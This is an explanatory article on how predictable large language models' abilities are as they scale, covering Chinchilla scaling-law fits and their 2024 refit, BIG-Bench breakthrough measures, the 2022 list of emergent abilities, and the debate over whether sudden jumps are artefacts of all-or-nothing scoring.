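# How Predictable Are the Abilities of Very Large Language Models?

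## What can be predicted about a larger language model, and what cannot?

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The core of the program is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. To train the network, developers show it some text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjust the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. They repeat this step over billions or trillions of tokens from web pages, books, news and computer code, in a stage called pre-training.

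Trained language models learn things that nobody enters into the network, such as that apples grow on trees or that the verb "bring" needs an object. Models presumably learn these things because they make the next token easier to guess. Both examples come from an explainer by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

Before training a larger model, developers can estimate fairly well how much better it will be at guessing the next word. They have found it much harder to foresee what else it will be able to do, such as add three-digit numbers or write a working program.

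### Loss, test scores and compute

The pre-training loss, technically called cross-entropy, measures how well a model predicts the next token, and a lower loss is better. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and these values are averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The loss would be 0.69 if that probability were always one half, and 2.30 if it were always one tenth.

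Researchers test a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A model's results on such tasks are called its downstream performance. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and random guessing gets a quarter of them right. A freshly pre-trained model only continues text, so researchers often test it by few-shot prompting, in which they put a few solved examples before the question as a pattern for the model to continue. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Most models that the public uses have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model further to follow instructions or reward it for good answers. The formulas below describe pre-training only.

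Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes, and there is a handy shortcut for it. For every token the network reads, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Reading D tokens with N parameters therefore costs about 2ND operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, 4ND, so the total is

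C ≈ 6ND

(Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those N needs more care.)

### How the loss falls with scale

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its parameters, training data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues published an influential one for language models in 2020. They advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Several later models with 175 to 530 billion parameters were trained on only about 300 billion tokens each.

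*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reached a different conclusion. DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 team had used one fixed training schedule for all its runs, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to. To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. The loss had followed a smooth curve throughout, but for two years developers drew the wrong conclusion from it about how to divide compute between model size and text.

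The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

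For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula's parameter term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94. For a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, close to the amount of text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for that size, the parameter term falls to 0.034, the data term to 0.077, and the predicted loss to 1.80. The larger model uses about 200 times as much compute (1.2 × 10^26 operations, compared with 5.9 × 10^23), and its predicted loss is 7% lower.

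How large this improvement looks depends on the measure. The part of the loss above the floor has more than halved, but the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a geometric average, calculated from the full loss) has risen only from about 14% to about 16.5%.

The published coefficients of the Chinchilla formula are not reliable to the second decimal place. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 245 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's figures, refitted the formula, and found that the published coefficients did not describe the data well. One cause was that the data exponent had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The other was that the fitting program stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed. The program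 also produced error bars so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify them. The refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss, 2022 coefficients | Loss, 2024 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
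| Imaginary larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

With the new coefficients, the same 200-fold increase in compute lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.88. Both fits show a modest fall in loss from a huge increase in compute, but their estimates of the lowest possible loss differ by nearly as much as the whole gain from the extra compute. Under the 2024 fit, no model of any size could reach the loss of 1.80 that the 2022 fit gives for the hypothetical model.

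The practical advice held up better than the coefficients. The 2022 values imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind used 20, which is also what the refitted formula gives. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), so the ratio hardly changes if the two exponents are nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers who want a model that is cheap to run make it smaller and train it for much longer.

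A loss figure also depends on the text used to measure it, so comparing losses across different text collections means very little. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for example, fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and found a loss floor of about 1.87.

The imaginary model has about 60 times the parameters of the largest model in the original fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests this kind of extrapolation on the original data. The Chinchilla formula describes the full set of runs well, but when it is fitted only to runs that used less compute and then used to predict those that used more, its errors grow as the gap in compute widens. Calling the loss "predictable" is fair for a somewhat larger model, but already a bit generous for one that takes 200 times as much compute to train.

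### What the loss leaves open

Even if the 1.80 were exactly right, we could not tell from it which tasks the trillion-parameter model can do that Chinchilla cannot, because the formula includes nothing about tasks.

Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate how loosely a model's loss is connected to its abilities. Their predicted losses differ by only a few hundredths, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured 60.0% on MMLU for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two, and two to five points worse in four (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic). Some of those four declines may be due to chance, but nobody could have predicted from the loss which subjects would gain fifteen points and which would gain nothing.

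In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, argue that loss on a broad range of text improves predictably with the resources spent on training, and that performance on many tasks improves with it on average. But they argue that nobody can predict a model's specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. They think the predictable improvement in loss drives investment, because a developer can calculate what a given improvement will cost. The developer still does not know exactly what the resulting model will be able to do.

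They argue that a model's average loss can be predictable even when its ability at a single task is not, because any single task is a tiny slice of everything the model predicts. They compare this to the weather, where a given day is harder to forecast than the average of a season. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a million is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. If a model goes from giving the right digit a 10% chance to giving it a nearly 100% chance, its loss on those tokens drops by 2.3, but its average loss over all text drops by about 0.000002, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

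"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" uses addition as its lead example. In GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2020, every version under 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The paper also reports that Gopher models under 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, while the full 280-billion model scored 60%. In its third example, a Google model for writing programs went from solving 6% of problems to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after barely improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

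These cases are weaker evidence of sudden improvement than they first seem. Two models as far apart as 6 and 280 billion parameters cannot show whether scores rose abruptly or gradually between those sizes. The programming case compares models closer in size, but the largest one still scores low. Other researchers later disputed the addition curve because of how the answers were scored. The three cases do support the narrower claim that extending a line through the small models' scores would have predicted the larger models' scores badly.

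Inputs, as well as scale, can make a language model's abilities surprising. People can type anything into a model, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, but players worked out how to steer it onto any topic they liked. Ganguli and colleagues also tried language models as recommendation systems, a job for which researchers normally build specialised software. Larger models did this better, with minimal effort from the researchers, who found the result surprising.

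A model can be better at a task than a test showed. For example, CSET notes that asking a model to "think step by step" can greatly improve its answers to mathematical problems with no further training. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the search for prompts, tools or extra training that improve a model's performance in this way. A model's outputs are also hard to predict, even when the model, topic and task are fixed.

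### Two meanings of "emergent"

Much of the argument about these surprises turns on the word "emergent", and researchers use it in two ways.

In the older and broader sense of the word, behaviour is emergent if it is learned rather than designed. A 2021 Stanford report by Bommasani and colleagues defined it as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". CSET points out that everything a neural network can do is emergent in this sense, since people design only its basic structure and the training procedure. Even a perfectly smooth and accurately forecast improvement in spelling would count, so emergent behaviour in this sense need not be surprising.

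Steinhardt (2021), a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, objected in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* that the Stanford definition of emergence better describes self-organising systems. He wanted the word to mean qualitative changes that come from increasing a quantity, as when ice melts on warming. Three months later, in the blog post *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, he defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". He used a separate term, "phase transitions", when these changes were sharp. His definition of emergence therefore did not require suddenness, although most people soon came to include it in the word's meaning.

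Steinhardt took the idea from the physicist Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972), which never uses the word "emergence". Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the fundamental laws, but he denied that anyone who knows them can in practice work out everything built on them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before anyone did.

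Anderson's examples include gradual changes as well as sharp ones. An ammonia molecule turns inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate, a heavier relative has no measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms never turns inside out. The rate falls step by step, and the last molecule in the series has a fixed left- or right-handed shape, which is a new kind of property. Anderson describes transitions as mathematically sharp only in the limit of very large systems.

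Under the definition that language-model researchers cite most, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The definition comes from a list of emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues published later in 2022. CSET notes that it includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues plainly meant both. Taken literally, it would also cover a professional basketball player's skills, which the player lacked at age five.

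One word therefore covers at least four claims, and in practice some can be true when others are false. An ability appears suddenly if its score jumps over a small increase in scale. It is predictable if a careful forecaster could have foreseen it from the results of smaller models. Melting, for example, is sudden but predictable. The recommendation skill grew with model size, yet it still surprised the researchers who measured it.

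Whether developers intended a model to have an ability is a separate question from whether the ability appears abruptly. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* mentions that GPT-3 could multiply two-digit numbers although nobody had explicitly trained it to. If developers did train models to multiply, performance might still rise just as abruptly as the models got larger.

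Larger models usually also get more compute, and often more or better text, so the extra parameters may not be the cause of a new ability. Steinhardt noticed that few-shot translation appeared at different sizes in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and thought the training text might explain the difference. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and beat it in 51 of 57 subjects. A statement such as "this ability appears at 100 billion parameters" is true, at best, for one family of models trained in one way.

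## Which abilities were reported to appear suddenly in larger models?

The best-known early case is arithmetic. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. Only exactly correct answers counted. The largest model solved 80% of the three-digit additions and 94% of the three-digit subtractions, but only about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones. The model with 13 billion parameters solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, and fewer than 10% of the other problems.

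Two-digit addition is the clearest example of the jump, because scores rise sharply between two models that are close in size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for prompts with zero, one, and fifty solved examples.

| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
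| One example | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 19.6 | 73.0 | 99.6 |
| Fifty examples | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |

With fifty examples in the prompt, accuracy rises from 12% to 56% when the model doubles in size. But the 13-billion-parameter model also improves from 15% to 73% when the prompt contains one example instead of none, though oddly it does worse with fifty than with one. Even in this first case, the size at which the ability appeared depended on the prompt.

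A model could also pass such a test by remembering sums from its training text. OpenAI's researchers searched that text for their three-digit problems, written in two common ways, and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers looked like failures to carry a digit, which also suggests that the model was calculating. The training text still mattered. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites evidence that models do better at arithmetic when the numbers in the problem are common in text collections.

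Not all of GPT-3's other results followed this pattern. Its scores for unscrambling words mostly rose smoothly with model size, and none of the eight models could restore a word spelled backwards.

### How BIG-Bench measured a breakthrough

Ten kinds of sums from one family of models can't show how common such jumps are. BIG-Bench, a 2022 collection of test tasks, gave researchers a much larger sample. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author took part, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks in areas such as linguistics, mathematics and common sense. They aimed for problems they believed the models of the time couldn't solve, and tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters.

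They also gave each task two numbers that describe the shape of its curve. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the formulas. Line up the models by size and call the change in score from one model to the next a step. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to the smaller model. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

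breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

If a score rises by the same amount at every step, breakthroughness and linearity both equal the number of steps. If nearly all of the rise happens in one or two steps, the median step is tiny, so breakthroughness becomes large and linearity falls.

On two-digit addition with fifty examples, GPT-3's score rises by 98 points over seven steps in model size. The median step is only 3 points, so breakthroughness is about 33, while linearity is about 4.1. A perfectly even rise would give 7 for both. The formulas don't account for how much the models differ in size. The doubling from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters and the thirteenfold increase from 13 to 175 billion each count as one step, so a large gap between model sizes can look like a breakthrough.

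*Artificial Scientific Discovery* reports that performance improved gradually and predictably on tasks that mainly needed knowledge or memory. Sudden breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or components, and on tasks with a brittle scoring rule. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists spotting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements, and a modified form of arithmetic as examples of tasks with high breakthroughness.

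### The list of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) generalized from these scattered results in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They plotted mostly published scores against training compute for GPT-3 and four families of models from Google and DeepMind (LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla). They defined an ability as emergent if only the larger models have it, but in practice they looked for scores that stay near random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rise well above it past some critical scale. They compared this pattern to a phase transition and argued that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

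| Test | Family | First model clearly above chance | Its training compute (FLOP) | Next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 6.7 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 13 billion |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 13 billion |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 7 billion |
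| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 7 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 62 billion |

These are the sizes of the smallest tested models that passed, though people often quote them as the point where an ability appears. The next smaller model is close in size only in the three-digit case, where the 13-billion-parameter model still got more than 90% of the sums wrong.

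Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They found 58 tasks that improved smoothly and 67 that they considered emergent. No model before PaLM could do 42 of the emergent tasks. On another 45 tasks, no model beat guessing. The other 40 fit none of these groups, for example because the scores were too noisy.

Sorting the tasks required judgement because "near random" has no exact boundary, and two of the researchers had to agree on each emergent task. Berti and colleagues give the chemical elements task as an example of a breakthrough, but Wei and colleagues list it as smooth.

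They found no clear pattern in which tasks were emergent. Analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, which surprised them because arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples of emergence. On MMLU, performance jumped most in the humanities and social sciences and least in the sciences.

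### A test that seemed out of reach

In the Word in Context task, a model reads two sentences that share a word and must decide whether the word means the same in both. Guessing gets half of the questions right. GPT-3 got 49.4%, even with 32 solved examples in the prompt, and rewording the task in several ways did not help much.

OpenAI's researchers offered a possible explanation in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 reads from left to right and learns only to predict the next token, which might make it worse at tasks that require looking back and comparing two passages. They thought it would be promising to try a model of similar size that reads in both directions. This was reasonable, since BERT-Large, a far smaller model that reads in both directions, scored 69.6%, although only after training on examples of the task.

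Google then trained PaLM, which reads from left to right like GPT-3. Wei and colleagues report that its score rose well above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters. Google had trained both sizes on the same 780 billion tokens, so the likely cause is the extra parameters and the compute that came with them. Left-to-right models can evidently do the task, though OpenAI's researchers may have been partly right, since a two-directional model might have passed at a smaller size. GPT-3 had made no real progress on the task across a 1,400-fold range of sizes, and a forecaster who extended that flat line would have been wrong.

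### Techniques that help only larger models

Wei and colleagues also called a technique "emergent" if it helps large models but has no effect on small ones or harms them. The most famous such technique is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include intermediate steps, so that the model writes out its own steps before its answer. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only in LaMDA models with at least 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues suggested that problems with many steps might need large models because a calculation with l sequential steps may require a number of layers proportional to l.

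Instruction tuning trains a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it follows instructions for tasks it has not seen. In the first experiments, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at 68 billion. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human ratings, and raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of much larger ones. Better training methods had lowered the apparent threshold about fiftyfold.

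Some techniques do not require a large model. Training models to write down the intermediate results of eight-digit additions began to help at 40 million parameters, a third of the size of the smallest GPT-3. The 2022 list of emergent abilities includes this method because even smaller models did not benefit from it.

### Thresholds that moved

Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability first appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data, architectures or training methods could lower it. In their results, for example, GPT-3 rose above near-zero accuracy on a BIG-Bench arithmetic task at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA did so only at 68 billion, with about five times the compute.

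"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion) scored near chance, but PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance. That PaLM model had used less training compute than either. It was trained on more code and more non-English text than LaMDA, and it split numbers into single digits, which might help with arithmetic. Nobody knows which difference mattered, because testing each one separately would have taken too much compute.

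Meta's LLaMA models, released in February 2023, are an even clearer case. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 46.9% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters had scored about as well as random guessing. Meta trained its model on about a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as were used for GPT-3, but because the model was much smaller than the largest GPT-3, training it took only about a quarter of the compute. Scoring well above chance on MMLU therefore doesn't require 175 billion parameters or 3 × 10^23 operations.

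In 2025, Zhao and colleagues studied a jump in MMLU scores in models with only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last part of each network and retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU-style questions. They attribute such jumps to the multiple-choice format, because a model that hasn't learned to answer in the required form scores badly even if it has learned the material.

### Progress before the jump

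Models can also improve at a task before their scores rise. Wei and colleagues measured the loss of LaMDA models on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. Models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance, but their loss fell as they got larger. On the multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities that the models gave to the right and wrong options at first changed together, and scores rose substantially once those probabilities diverged.

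*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a similar pattern in models of up to 175 billion parameters. On six breakthrough tasks, accuracy climbed steeply once the model's perplexity on general text fell below 8. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.1.) In the two largest models, the gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point. Twelve linear tasks improved gradually.

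Critics could cite these findings to argue that the jumps come from how answers are scored. Wei and colleagues had considered that possibility and thought it was a partial explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests and under some scoring rules that give partial credit. They admitted that they couldn't predict from the loss curves where a score would start to rise sharply.

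### What later research added

Berti and colleagues count 137 abilities in the 2022 lists and describe several attempts to examine such abilities in other ways. Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four model families on 22 tasks without giving them solved examples. The models did only slightly better than guessing, except on one task that depends on memory and one on grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed abilities mostly come from learning from examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues doubt that this still holds for newer models, citing high scores since then. Their doubt is reasonable, but high scores alone don't show how the models achieved them.

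Sun and Wang (2025) examined public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six tests, and for 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found continuous curves with no sharp transitions on all twelve tests, though some curves rose and fell in waves. This is good evidence against a universal threshold but weaker evidence against jumps within a single family, because if each family jumps at a different size, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did in arithmetic, pooling them will smooth the jumps away.

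Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think that benchmark curves are the wrong evidence for emergence. They count an ability as emergent only if the network has reorganised itself so that a simpler description of its internal workings explains the behaviour. Berti and colleagues largely agree, and note that researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities against this standard.

These tests are now mostly of historical interest. Berti and colleagues cite scores of 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on grade-school word problems, the kind of task on which chain-of-thought prompting first stood out, and 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 on graduate-level science questions. A model that solves such word problems has little trouble with three-digit sums, and developers rarely report results on Word in Context any more.

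Newer models do well on some of the 45 tasks that defeated every model in 2022, which Wei and colleagues had called prime candidates for future emergence. One was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test built on those puzzles, and 87.5% when it could use far more computing power. But today's models also go through far more post-training than those of 2022, and many of them reason at length before they answer, so their success does not show that the older models failed because they were too small.

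## Are the sudden jumps produced by the way answers are scored?

Many of the tests that seemed to show sudden jumps in ability give each answer either full marks or none. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit answer right scores no better than one that gets them all wrong. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that such scoring can make steady improvement look like a leap. They accepted the published scores but doubted that the models themselves had changed abruptly. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

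They understood an emergent ability to be one whose score rises sharply at a model size that nobody could predict. But researchers can explain why the rise looks sharp without being able to predict the size at which it will happen, and much of the later dispute is about the difference between the two.

### How a smooth loss becomes a sudden score

The argument begins with scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law when the number of parameters N grows:

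loss(N) = (N / c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, it has no floor on the loss. This is reasonable for arithmetic, because a sum has one right answer and a perfect model could predict its digits with zero loss.

Undoing the logarithm in the definition of loss gives a probability:

chance that one token is right = exp(−loss)

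Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if every one of them is right. If an error in one token has no bearing on errors in the others, the chances multiply:

chance that the whole answer is right = exp(−loss)^L = exp(−L × loss)

A less strict score is the token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is roughly the number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − exp(−loss)).

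Imagine four models, each ten times as large as the one before, and suppose that each tenfold increase halves the loss.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Chance that one token is right | 37% | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| Chance that all 5 tokens are right | 0.7% | 8% | 29% | 54% |
| Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
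| Chance that all 20 tokens are right | below 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.7% | 8% |

Both rows describe the same answers from the same models. The percentage of perfect five-token answers barely changes at first and then rises by 20 points or more at each step, while the number of wrong tokens falls most at the first step.

The last row shows the effect of longer answers. Difficulty depends only on the product of length and loss, so a twenty-token answer at a loss of 0.25 is exactly as hard as a five-token answer at a loss of 1.0. On the usual plot, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the model size, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. The rise then comes at a larger model size, after a longer stretch in which the models seem to have learned nothing.

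Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the answer may be a single token. The usual rule gives one mark if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. Suppose four models of increasing size give the right answer to a two-option question probabilities of 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%. Under the usual rule, they score 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which in the two-option case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls steadily from 0.49 to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.09 (lower is better). The usual rule produces a jump in the score for a whole test of such questions only if the probability of the right answer passes 50% on many of them at about the same model size. Otherwise, the average score rises gradually.

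### What a small test can miss

The smallest model in the example gets 0.7% of the five-token answers right. On a test with 100 questions, it has a 51% chance of getting none right. In that case, a researcher would record its score as zero and might conclude that the model could not do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. Scores on a 100-question test can only change in steps of one percentage point, and some tests are much coarser. Wei and colleagues examined an emergent BIG-Bench task on logical arguments that had only 32 questions, so each was worth about three points. An all-or-nothing rule makes the problem worse because it pushes small models' scores close to zero. A researcher would need to ask the second model in the table about 22,000 questions, on average, to see one correct twenty-token answer.

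Another way to improve the resolution is to let the model try the same question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, did this with a method called PassUntil. The model keeps answering until it has passed a question r times, usually once or twice, and if this takes K attempts, they estimate its success rate as r/K. They allowed up to about 100,000 attempts per question. Their models had between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters, and the tasks included writing short programs and naming films from strings of emoji, an ability that researchers often cite as emergent. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with model size.

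At such low rates, it is hard to tell skill from luck. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model might produce them by accident. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement. Still, these results support the claim that a score of zero can hide real progress.

### Three tests of the explanation

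Schaeffer and colleagues first retested GPT-3 models on arithmetic, using two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions with two solved examples in each prompt. The familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits when they counted only perfect answers, but performance improved smoothly with model size when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. They then generated more test questions and found that every model, including the smallest, did better than chance even when only perfect answers counted. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula implies.

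This is good evidence that the small models had learned something. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth, because OpenAI offered outside users only four sizes at the time: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. OpenAI did not offer the 13-billion-parameter model, where it had originally seen the jump in two-digit addition.

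Schaeffer and colleagues could not get the outputs of most other models, so for their second test they analysed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly, it should do so under every sensible metric. Using a formula much like BIG-Bench's breakthroughness score, they found possible emergence under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. They also checked a list of emergent tasks that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, and over 92% of those cases used one of two metrics, exact string match or multiple-choice grade.

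The 92% is less conclusive than it sounds because it depends on how common the two metrics are. If nine in ten BIG-Bench tasks used one of them, a random list of tasks would show about the same share. Schaeffer and colleagues make a better statistical point about how many results researchers had to choose from. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (they write a million, which seems to be a slip). A few of these would show a jump by chance, and differences between training runs could add more.

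BIG-Bench had published the LaMDA models' outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. On tasks where the multiple-choice grade jumped, they calculated the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. Later critics attacked this part of the study most directly.

In the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. With handwritten characters, they counted a success only if a network classified every image in a series correctly, which again turned a gradual improvement into a jump. Since a metric can create a jump by itself, the explanation is plausible for language models, but these experiments can't show that the metric caused any particular jump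 in them.

Wei and colleagues still saw jumps under partial-credit metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with that of a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in their appendix that these metrics are themselves sharp. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, and its standard form gives a zero if any run length has no match. The three-word answer "hello there general" therefore scores zero even against an identical reference, because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, a small change in the error per token changed both BLEU and ROUGE scores a lot. But the simulations do not cover BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity that Wei and colleagues had also used.

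### How well the formula fits

Schaeffer and colleagues say that the independence assumption is false. A model that fails to carry a digit may get several later digits wrong. They kept the assumption because the resulting curves look like the published ones, and they acknowledge in the appendix that one step of the derivation uses an approximation that isn't mathematically rigorous.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested newer models on eight repetitive tasks, such as addition and reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts. They report that independent errors do not fit the data well. Instead they assume that small inaccuracies build up over the length of the task, and that the model makes a mistake once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for the accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model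 could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 and a task of length c it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

If a model gets 90% of ten-step problems right, this formula predicts 44% for twenty steps and 13% for forty. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, which assumes independent errors, predicts 81% and 66%. Accuracy under this formula stays high for short tasks and then falls much faster than under theirs, though for very long tasks it is the higher of the two. Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula fit closely in most cases and failed completely in one. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which reason at length before answering, and they varied the length of the task rather than the size of the model. Their results give reason to doubt the simpler formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, but they don't show how GPT-3's errors were related.

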